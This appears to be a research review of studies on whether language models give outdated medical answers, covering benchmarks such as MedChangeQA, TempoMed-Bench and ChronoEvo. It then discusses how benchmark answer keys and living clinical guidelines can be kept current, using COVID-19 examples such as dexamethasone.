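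Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. This gives an evaluator much less control than a snapshot of CORD-19 did. Few developers publish the text itself, so outsiders cannot check whether it included a particular trial. Even if it did, the old finding may have appeared far more often than the new one. A model may therefore give an outdated answer because the new evidence was missing, because the old evidence outweighed it, or because the model learned the new evidence but reasoned badly from it.

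### 512 questions whose verdict changed

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built their questions from systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question. They collected the abstracts of reviews that Cochrane, an international organisation, published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels (supported, refuted or not enough information). The dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 labelled questions.

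Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and its conclusion had changed for 512 of them. These 512 questions form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, which gives each question its latest label and its most recent outdated one. A physician and an author trained in biomedical engineering checked them all by hand. Most often, a question that had lacked enough evidence for a verdict later received one. For example, a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for preventing repeat urinary infections in children called for better trials. The 2019 version concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

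Vladika and colleagues had eight models answer the questions without any documents, then scored the answers against the outdated labels and again against the latest ones. They treat the difference between the two scores as a rough measure of how much outdated knowledge a model holds.

### The measure on ten invented questions

The score is macro F1, here averaged over three labels. For a single label, the F1 formula simplifies to

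F1 = 2 × matches / (times the model gave the label + times the key contains it)

Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows, with "yes" for supported, "no" for refuted and "unclear" for not enough information.

| Question | Outdated label | Latest label | Model's answer | Agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unclear | yes | yes | latest |
| 2 | unclear | yes | yes | latest |
| 3 | unclear | yes | unclear | outdated |
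| 4 | unclear | yes | unclear | outdated |
| 5 | unclear | no | no | latest |
| 6 | unclear | no | unclear | outdated |
| 7 | yes | unclear | yes | outdated |
| 8 | yes | unclear | unclear | latest |
| 9 | no | yes | no | outdated |
| 10 | yes | no | unclear | neither |

The two scores are then:

| Label | F1 against outdated labels | F1 against latest labels |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33 | 2 × 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.50 |
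| no | 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 | 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.40 |
| unclear | 2 × 3 / (5 + 6) = 0.55 | 2 × 1 / (5 + 2) = 0.29 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The model scores 12 points lower on the latest labels, which could reflect old knowledge or mistakes in reasoning. For example, suppose its explanation for question 4 correctly describes the newest review, including a small benefit with low certainty, but then wrongly treats "low certainty" as "not enough information". The answer would count as outdated because the old label happened to be "unclear", even though the model's knowledge is current.

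If the model had answered "yes" to question 4, it would have scored 0.45 on the outdated labels and 0.47 on the latest ones. Correcting this one reasoning error would have made the model look slightly up to date rather than outdated.

### What the eight models scored

One such error hardly matters among 512 questions, but a habit does. "Not enough information" is the outdated label for 237 of the questions and the latest label for only 160. A program that always gave that answer would score 5.2 points lower on the latest labels than on the outdated ones, although it knows no medicine at all. A program that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher on the latest labels. Most of the models' actual differences fall within that range:

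| Model | F1, outdated labels | F1, latest labels | Difference | Answers matching the outdated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
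| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |

Each difference here is one score minus the other. Vladika and colleagues report differences of +2.9 for OLMo 2 and −1.5 for BioMistral, which do not match the scores they give.

They conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. The scores only weakly support this, because guessing at random among the three labels would earn an F1 of about 33 against either the current or the outdated labels, and would match the outdated label a third of the time. The models scored somewhat higher on the full set of 16,501 questions, from 36.5 to 45.7, so the questions whose answers changed seem to be unusually hard.

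The models' explanations are better evidence. When asked whether probiotics prevent a dangerous bowel disease in very premature babies, Mistral answered "supported" and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. In the 2023 version, the reviewers called for more trials, and its label is "not enough information". Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong label can come from faulty logic or a misread question, but report that outdated references were the most common cause in the many answers they inspected. They give no count. They also describe as outdated a Llama answer about preventing malaria in people with sickle cell disease, although it matched neither the old label nor the new one.

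They also looked for a cause in the training data. OLMo 2 is the only one of the eight models whose training text is fully public, and that text mentions the titles of older reviews more often than those of newer ones. This is consistent with the idea that models learn old findings better because those findings are repeated more. But OLMo 2 was also one of only two models that scored higher on the latest labels, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

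### Guidelines with a date in the question

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, separated outdated knowledge from other mistakes more clearly. They linked successive versions of guidelines from the same medical society and had language models extract and check the recommendations that had changed. They turned each of the 721 changes into a multiple-choice question about a patient and called the set TempoMed-Bench. One option follows the newer guideline, one follows the older guideline, two are plausible but wrong under both, and the last is "I don't know". Every question names the guideline and its year.

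A model that merely reasons badly should often pick one of the two wrong options, whereas a model with old knowledge should pick the older recommendation. The results for six of the 14 models were:

| Model | Newer guideline | Older guideline | Wrong under both | "I don't know" | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
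| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.3% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |

GPT-5 chose the older recommendation about five times as often as the two wrong options combined. Careless reasoning alone can't easily explain this, but it doesn't prove that the model was relying on old knowledge, because a recommendation that a medical society once made is probably more convincing than one a language model invented for a test. GPT-4o scored low mostly because it declined to answer. When it chose between the newer and older recommendations, it chose the newer one 86% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5.

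Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping sharply at each model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer guidance appears less often in the training text. A model's cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to what it has learned, since it may know little about guidance from the years just before the cutoff.

They then changed only the year in each question, so that the older recommendation became the correct answer. For example, a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist and diabetes counts as obese under a Korean society's 2024 guideline but not under its 2022 guideline, which required an index of at least 25. On the questions with the older year, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on the newer guidelines.

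A model that always gives the latest answer serves a patient who asks today, but it fails whenever the question asks about an earlier date. A lawyer or researcher who needs to know whether a doctor's decision in 2022 was reasonable would get the wrong standard. The test probably exaggerates this weakness, though, because its patient cases and answer options were written so that the newer recommendation would be correct.

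In a further test, Guan and colleagues asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether a guideline supported the old statement and whether one supported the new statement. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new in the right year in only 3.6% of cases, which is two cases if the sample was 55, as the published percentages suggest. The ideal pattern also required a "yes" to the old statement in every year before the change, even though the older guidelines in the benchmark all date from 2001 or later. A model that correctly denied that such guidance existed in 2000 would not have matched the pattern.

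### Showing the model the change

Neither of these tests shows whether a model can use new evidence once it has it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, set out to test that directly. They started from the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench, and GPT-5 extracted and verified 1,709 changed recommendations, which make up a benchmark called ChronoEvo. Models gave a recommendation under three conditions:

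| Condition | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | only the clinical subject | what the model learned in training |
| Prior-only | the subject and the earlier recommendation | whether seeing old advice pulls the answer towards it |
| Full-evidence | the earlier recommendation and passages from the new guideline | whether the model can revise the advice correctly |

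Comparing closed-book with prior-only answers isolates the influence of the old recommendation, and comparing prior-only with full-evidence answers isolates the benefit of the new passages. The main results come only from the full-evidence condition, so they measure how well models apply an update but can't show how much outdated knowledge the models had beforehand.

GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it recognised the direction of the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the change. For example, a Spanish rectal cancer guideline in TempoMed-Bench reserved "watch and wait", an alternative to surgery, for trials and selected patients in 2021. In 2025 it recommended that doctors present this as an option after a well-documented complete response to earlier treatment. An answer that only recommended offering "watch and wait" would recognise the direction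 of the change but omit the complete response that makes this option safe.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

All 14 models recognised changes more often than they fully included them. Some gap is inevitable because full inclusion is a stricter test. The answer format also affects the size of the gap, since the instructions asked for a concise recommendation and longer recommendations were less likely to be fully included.

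Qwen3-4B left something out or got something wrong in 41.5% of its answers, but it wrongly kept outdated content in only 5.9%. It kept outdated content most often when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%), and least often when a guideline had added a new one (3.0%). Additions account for 541 of the 1,709 changes, so almost a third of the benchmark has no old recommendation to replace.

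Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the main problem was incomplete answers, and their share barely changed.

Two surgeons independently judged 300 answers and then settled their disagreements. They found that 92% of the answers recognised the change and 52% included all of it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically incorrect, and a doctor could have accepted the other 83. Clinical correctness is therefore the more useful measure for someone deciding whether to use a model. Even GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong recommendation about one time in twelve when supplied with the relevant passages.

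### Does searching solve the problem?

A model that can search may not need to rely on its memory. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers had reported for any of the models tested. The models with reported cutoffs could not have learned the new answers from their training text, so the evaluator regains some of the control that a snapshot provided. The facts included 62 changes to FDA drug labels, along with football transfers, company results and other subjects.

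Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23% of the open questions correctly. With its own web search, it answered 93.5% correctly, not counting questions it declined. Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, also answered from the same list of search results, with accuracy ranging from 85.8% to 95.4%.

Most of the remaining errors occurred when models answered from the short extracts in the list of results without opening a page. Luna did so in 54% of its own web searches. In August 2026 it said Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after he was replaced, citing an old article on the company's website. Across all models using the shared list, answers from extracts alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

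That comparison alone does not prove that opening pages prevents errors, since better models may open more of them. In a more convincing test, Walters and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt for each of 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of the claims when it had to find the page itself and none when it was given the page. The smaller Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49 when given the page, down from 16.

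They then examined which answer each layer favoured when a prompt contained both the old claim and the current page. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the upper layers favoured the new answer at first, but the last few switched to the old one. The model had evidently processed the new information, so a better search engine would not have fixed those errors.

Sport caused many of the worst failures, and Walters and colleagues point out that its answers usually sit in the first line of a page. Drug labels are long and need more interpretation. High accuracy on short facts may therefore not carry over to medical advice, and tests with medical questions found smaller and less reliable gains:

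- Vladika and colleagues added the first PubMed abstract that a search returned for each of their 512 questions. The scores of five models on the latest labels rose by between 3.2 and 16.2 points, but none exceeded 42.2. The first abstract may itself have been out of date.
- Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of biomedical search tools. With one set, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on newer guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on older ones. With the other, it fell to 76.6% on the newer guidelines.

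Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between retrieved documents for the limited gains. In their example, the model found the right guideline but still wrongly answered a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour. The search record shows that PubMed returned the guideline's abstract, which does not describe the follow-up schedule. The missing text may explain the error just as well as conflicting text does.

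Developers can also retrain a model on the changes instead of having it search for them. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, rewrote the same updates to cancer guidelines as four kinds of training exercise and gave each the same training budget. The results depended on the format, so a developer cannot assume that a model has learned a new guideline just because its training included the text.

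### When the sources disagree

Retrieval can also return an old finding together with the new one. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) studied a related case in *When Evidence Conflicts*. They tested six open models, all small by current standards (4 to 14 billion parameters), on 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it.

| Documents given to the model | Average accuracy |
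|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

When the models had both pages, with the correct one first, they did no better than with no pages. Reversing the order of the same two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. An evaluator who tests only one order could therefore mistake the effect of a favorable order for an ability to weigh evidence.

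Han and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by letting models decline uncertain questions. A score that combined the model's confidence with a separate detector of likely errors chose safer questions to answer than confidence alone did. But they trained a different detector for each test condition, and a real system would not know in advance that all its documents were wrong. When all the documents were wrong, a detector trained on other conditions did slightly worse than chance.

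Their conflicts are between right and wrong web pages, not between old and new research. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, came closer to the latter. They gave five open models PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025, asked about 1,476 medicines, and compared the answers with leaflets from Australia's medicines regulator. Word overlap with the leaflets fell when they chose the abstracts that contradicted one another most instead of those that best matched the question. They report an average fall of 18.2%, but the scores in their table give about 12%.

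Even that smaller figure overstates the effect of contradiction. Word overlap still fell by about 9% with the abstracts that contradicted one another least, so most of the loss probably came from using less relevant abstracts. Word overlap is also a poor test of whether advice is current, as the BioASQ results suggested.

### Retracted papers in the answers

Retracted papers are a special case because their text may look the same after retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%, and the models' detailed explanations were usually wrong.

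The models very rarely called a sound paper retracted, so they had learned something. But they were prompted to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction. Some may have followed this instruction too literally, so the test could understate what they had learned.

People seldom ask whether a paper has been retracted, so it matters more whether a model mentions it unprompted. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable studies, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

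Tools with web access can check whether a paper has been retracted, but not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, a tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, state whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did all five correctly for eight papers, Claude for seven, and Gemini and ChatGPT 4 for six. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are sold as research tools, did so for none. Depending on the tool, between two and eight of the 15 papers appeared in the topic overviews without a warning.

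*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested language models on 93 questions written from retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o's answers relied on retracted papers 74 times, Grok 3's 53 times and DeepSeek's once. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers rather than recognized that they were retracted. An answer that relies on a retracted paper can still be true, since other evidence may support it.

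### Newer models and COVID-19

The three main studies tested very different generations of models. Vladika and colleagues used models released between August 2023 and January 2025, Guan and colleagues went up to GPT-5, and Zeng and colleagues went up to GPT-5.6 Sol. None tested a Claude or Gemini model, and by December 2026 there were newer models than any they used. The low scores on MedChangeQA in particular may be poor evidence of how current systems perform. In the more recent ChronoEvo results, larger models generally did better, but within each model family the gap between recognising a change and including all of it did not shrink significantly with size.

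None of the three studies reports separate results for COVID-19, although MedRevQA covers nearly all fields of medicine up to January 2024 and so probably includes some COVID-19 reviews. Han and colleagues took their questions from the TREC Health Misinformation tracks of 2019, 2021 and 2022, but not from the 2020 track, which was devoted to COVID-19.

The datasets also would not represent well how quickly answers changed during the pandemic. MedChangeQA keeps only one outdated label per question, and TempoMed-Bench dates its questions by year. Both are too coarse for a question such as whether hydroxychloroquine had emergency authorisation, because the answer changed twice within three months.

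## How can an answer key be kept current, and at what cost?

MedChangeQA and TempoMed-Bench both record medical answers that have changed, but each is itself a fixed file. When reviewers or medical societies next revise their conclusions, some of the "latest" answers in these files will be out of date. An evaluator can accept this and state the key's date, or pay for continuing work. There are five main options:

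| Method | What it measures | What it misses | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the key and state its date | Agreement with the evidence of one day | Every later change | The original authors, once |
| Give each answer a start and end date | Whether a reply was right on the day the system gave it | Changes since someone last extended the dates | A person with medical knowledge, who finds and dates each change |
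| Put the as-of date in the question | Whether a system can answer for a stated day | Whether it gives the current answer when nobody mentions a date | The question writer, who also needs dated answers |
| Replace the questions at intervals | How well systems handle recent facts | Whether they notice that an old answer has changed | The organisers, at every interval |
| Judge the answers again when new evidence arrives | Agreement with current evidence | Changes that nobody has noticed | Experts who follow the literature |

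Freezing the answer key requires no work after release and lets researchers compare systems tested years apart. The other methods require either more work at the start or ongoing work.

### Three replies about dexamethasone

Suppose someone asks a system on 1 May, 1 July and 1 December 2020 whether dexamethasone reduces deaths from COVID-19. Each time, the system replies that there is no evidence the drug does. On 16 June, the RECOVERY investigators had announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on oxygen or ventilators.

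The key frozen in May accepts "no evidence", and the key frozen in December accepts only the RECOVERY finding. The dated key accepts "no evidence" until 15 June and the RECOVERY finding from 16 June.

| Date of the reply "no evidence" | Key frozen in May | Key frozen in December | Key with dated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | right | wrong | right |
| 1 July | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 December | right | wrong | wrong |
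| Score | 3/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 |

The May key gives the system credit even though it has not updated its answers. The December key marks the first reply wrong, although no system could have known the result in May. Only the dated key distinguishes the reply that was right when it was given from the two that were out of date.

The choice of key can also change which system scores higher. A second system that switched to the RECOVERY finding by 1 July would score 1/3 under the May key, 2/3 under the December key and 3/3 under the dated key. Under the May key, it would therefore rank below the system that never updated.

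An answer key with dated answers needs a rule for when an answer changes. If the evaluator waits for a published paper instead of relying on an announcement, the July reply counts as correct, because the trial's paper on dexamethasone appeared later that month.

### Four early tests of changing answers

Researchers had already tried most of these methods on general-knowledge questions. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) used dated answers. Crowdworkers first marked which questions in existing datasets had answers that change over time. For those from Natural Questions, a worker searched Wikipedia and wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one, and the start and end dates of each. The researchers then picked dates within those periods and added them to the questions, as in "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?"

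Even this was hard to do consistently. Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.62 when they decided whether an answer changes over time and 0.57 when they checked answers. The timelines also hold only two answers each and depend on a copy of Wikipedia from February 2021. For hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorisation, which went from "no" to "yes" and back to "no", such a timeline would leave out the first "no".

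*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) gave every question a date and a link to a dated news article. The corpus held about 11 million articles from 2007 to 2020, and the test had about 36,000 questions dated 2020. Roughly half were about news from the month before the question's date, and the rest about older events. This split let the researchers measure separately whether a model had learned new facts and whether it had forgotten old ones.

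StreamingQA evaluated models each quarter, using all articles up to the end of that quarter. A system answering a question dated 1 June 2020 could therefore read articles from 30 June, after the dexamethasone announcement. This hardly matters for most news questions, but for a medical question, the system's documents could contain the new answer while the key still held the old one. *OKBench* (2025) reports that StreamingQA received no updates after publication. StreamingQA's answers stay valid for their dates, but it cannot test newer knowledge.

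*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the questions instead. Every Saturday at 3 am GMT, it posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Systems had a week to answer them. In the first year, which produced 1,470 questions, GPT-3 answered 66.5% correctly with Google search results and 44.9% without any documents.

Kasai and colleagues allowed later comparisons on an old week's questions if the new system used only information available that week, which is hard to ensure. In the first six weeks, the accuracy of GPT-3 with search held steady for about 24 hours after the questions appeared, then fell substantially. A researcher who reruns old questions with a live search engine may therefore get a lower score even though the model has not changed.

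The questions were extracted every week with the help of a script, and the plan was to continue. According to *HalluLens* (2025), regular updates lasted until December 2023, about a year and a half after the real-time evaluations began.

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) kept the same questions and updated the answers. Their test, FreshQA, has 600 questions in four groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year, and those containing a false assumption that the system has to point out. To keep the work manageable, they left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and gave each remaining question an expected date for its next review.

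The FreshLLMs team promises updates "weekly or upon request" on its project page, where it also thanks five people for help with them and asks users to report changes it has missed. A copy of the release list stored by Ecosyste.ms in May 2025 shows 54 versions between 26 February 2024 and 6 May 2025. A weekly schedule would have produced 63. The longest gap, from 18 December to 3 February, lasted almost seven weeks.

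That is a good record for a small team. The old versions are also useful because they form a series of dated keys, so an evaluator can mark a reply from October 2024 against that month's version. Vu and colleagues advise testing on the latest version, but two papers that follow this advice in different months will report scores from different keys.

### Newer tests and their upkeep

Since 2025, developers have tried to automate more of this work. *OKBench* produces new question sets on demand without human writers. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses software agents that search the web for facts dated 1 January 2026 or later and must open each page they rely on. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes DynaQuest, which needs little human supervision because it builds its updates from structured edit logs.

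Edit logs work for facts that someone already records in a structured form, such as who currently holds an office, and they might also work for a drug's legal status. But no log records when the evidence on dexamethasone became strong enough to change the answer.

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) uses an answer key with a separate answer for every interval. Models read a long text in small pieces while the questions stay the same. Across 14 models, average accuracy fell in later intervals, especially where the evidence for a change appeared only once. A model that missed that evidence kept giving the wrong answer. Asking models the three dexamethasone questions would reveal the same kind of error.

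*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) puts the current date and time in the prompt, so the as-of date is clear even if the question omits it. The prompt also includes an instruction to prefer the most recent credible update when sources conflict. That rule is reasonable for news but risky for medicine, where a small new study should not outweigh an older trial with thousands of patients.

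ForecastBench avoids outdated keys by asking for the probability of events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark collects new questions and outcomes every night. An evaluator could also ask about a trial's result before it is known, but this would measure how well a system predicts evidence rather than how well it reports existing evidence.

Automation does not remove the cost of maintenance. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) warns that changing benchmarks cost more to maintain, that their creators may change the standard for success, and that many fields have no regular supply of fresh data. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) uses the term "benchmark maintenance debt" for the backlog of defects that developers must repair or retire. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, needed an updated version even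 though people and language models had reviewed its tasks.

### A freshness check that missed a medical change

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) has one of the most carefully dated medical answer keys. Its 142 questions test Australian clinical rules, such as which patients qualify for a subsidised drug. For each answer, Epstein, a general practitioner, recorded the source's web address, the date he read it, the exact sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. A program downloads each source again and checks that the sentence is still there.

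The program missed an outdated answer about how long a teenager should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline shortened the minimum to five years in 2020. An old review can stay online unchanged after a guideline has replaced its advice, so an evaluator has to check for newer sources as well as confirm that the quoted sentence is still there.

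Of the 28 models tested, 19 gave the current answer and were marked wrong, while eight gave the 2017 answer and were marked right. Epstein had stored the replies, so he could correct the key and rescore them without running the models again. He had also tested each model with the supporting text in the prompt, but for this question that text was the old rule, so he had to discard those 28 results.

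The correction moved each model's score by only 0.7 points, but small errors in the key can still matter when a test has a pass mark. Epstein calculated that if the key were wrong on two of the questions the leading model was marked as getting right, the model's result against his 95% standard would change from undecided to failed.

### What living reviews and guidelines cost

Medical researchers faced the same maintenance problem before AI evaluators did. A living systematic review, like WHO's living guideline, changes as new studies appear. In *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) found 97 living reviews on COVID-19 published by November 2022.

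Living reviews need a rule for when to publish an update. Cochrane suggests publishing either on a fixed schedule or when new evidence is likely to affect the conclusions. The protocol *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) had two investigators add new trials every week, while a steering committee judged whether the new evidence justified publication. The committee also met monthly to decide whether weekly searches were still necessary.

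Many teams could not keep this up. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined 25 reviews in June 2023:

| Times updated | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Never | 13 |
| Once | 8 |
| Twice or more | 4 |

Six reviews had announced a fixed update schedule of four to six months, but only one had kept to it. The median time from searching the literature to publishing a version was 152 days. For the 16 treatment and prevention reviews still officially "living", De Silva and colleagues found 119 trials that could have been added to the 118 already covered.

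The conclusions may still have been right despite those missing trials, and the review authors who were interviewed generally believed theirs were current. But readers could not easily tell, because only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode gave them a way to see studies found after publication.

In interviews, six authors who had worked on 14 of the reviews described problems that help explain the delays, including lost funding, the burden of screening search results, slow editing and a return to normal work as the emergency eased. The problem predates COVID-19. In a pilot reported in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, teams found between 5 and 96 new studies per review but formally republished only one.

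Guideline organisations with permanent staff did better. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) examined 26 guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Staff searched for new evidence every week and checked ongoing trials every month. A relevant study, a policy change, a drug safety warning or a shift in hospital admissions or deaths could trigger an update. Updates appeared an average of 29 days later, although the paper gives the starting point as the trigger in one place and the decision to update in another.

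How long advice lasted depended heavily on its subject:

| Type of recommendation | Number | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 739 days |
| Organisation of services | 620 | 739 days |
| Drug treatments | 205 | 335 days |
| Treatments based on quantitative evidence | 58 | 205 days |

The last row is probably the best guide for an answer key about treatments. It suggests checking those answers at least every few months, though answers about how hospitals organise care can wait much longer. These lifespans only roughly indicate how often an answer changes, because McFarlane and colleagues also counted minor edits and the withdrawal of whole guidelines.

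Australia's living guidelines show what faster updating takes. *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* reports that staff looked for new evidence daily. They published 74 versions between April 2020 and May 2023, about one every two weeks, and the number of recommendations grew from nine to more than 200. The national taskforce that produced the guidelines eventually had 36 member organisations. According to *Care for adults with COVID‐19*, the taskforce could update a guideline within days of a major study. The updates had stopped by August 2023.

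### Could these rules decide when an answer has changed?

An evaluator can use the triggers to decide when to recheck an answer, but not to decide what the answer should be. A new trial led the NICE team to discuss whether the advice should change, and people made that decision. A program can search for new trials every week, but someone still has to judge whether a trial is large and sound enough to change the answer key.

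The evaluator can rely on a guideline panel's judgment by changing the answer when a named guideline changes. This costs little and gives each change a documented date, but it delays updates. If a panel took NICE's average of 29 days to act on the dexamethasone announcement, "no evidence" would remain the correct answer in the key until mid-July. At Cochrane's median of 152 days, it would remain until mid-November, five months after UK hospitals had adopted the drug.

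A sensible compromise is to record the dates of the trigger and the panel's decision, and to exclude replies given between them from the score. The evaluator would then neither penalise a system for waiting for expert advice nor reward it for ignoring a major trial. If the panel decides that the trial does not change the advice, the old answer stands and those replies can be scored after all.

Not every answer needs frequent checking. The Australian taskforce's pregnancy panels, described in *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce*, chose questions for living updates partly by their likely effect on patients, the uncertainty of existing evidence and the chance of new evidence. An evaluator could use the same criteria to decide which answers to check weekly and which to check once a year. Each guideline the key relies on also needs a backup, because answers taken from a guideline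 stop being updated when the guideline does.

### Using language models to find and fix old answers

Language models can take over part of the checking. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, used them to compare five popular benchmarks with current information. One model picked out questions whose answers change over time, and others searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the latest answers. By July 2025, the latest answers differed from the answer key for 24% to 64% of these questions, depending on the benchmark.

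The highest figure, for BoolQ, is hard to believe. BoolQ questions have only "yes" or "no" answers, so the answers to almost two-thirds of the time-sensitive ones would have had to reverse since 2019. Errors in the search or in comparing answers probably explain some of these reversals. Annotators reviewed 105 results and judged that 89.5% accurately reflected the evidence the system had found, with a kappa of 0.6 between annotators. That check would not catch an answer copied correctly from an outdated page.

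Marking replies against a current key is easier to automate than updating the key. Vu and colleagues built an automatic judge for FreshQA that agreed with human markers 96.5% of the time when only the main answer had to be right and 96% when every detail did. People still have to update the key it uses.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, let models challenge the key itself. They had specialists label claims from AI-written research reports as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. If a model disagreed with a label, it had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided whether to change the label before anyone calculated the model's score. Claims with known answers, hidden among the others, measured how accurate the specialists were:

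| Round | Model whose work the specialists reviewed | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours, but the three rounds of revision accounted for only about a third of the time spent on these claims. Having specialists review only a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from reviewing them all.

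Specialists did not simply accept the models' answers. On the hidden claims, in 13.3% of cases they started with the right answer and kept it despite a wrong model answer, and in 2.8% a wrong model answer misled them. These results concern mistakes in labels, not answers that changed over time, and the researchers had inserted errors into most of the hidden claims. Recognising that a new trial has overturned an old one may be harder.

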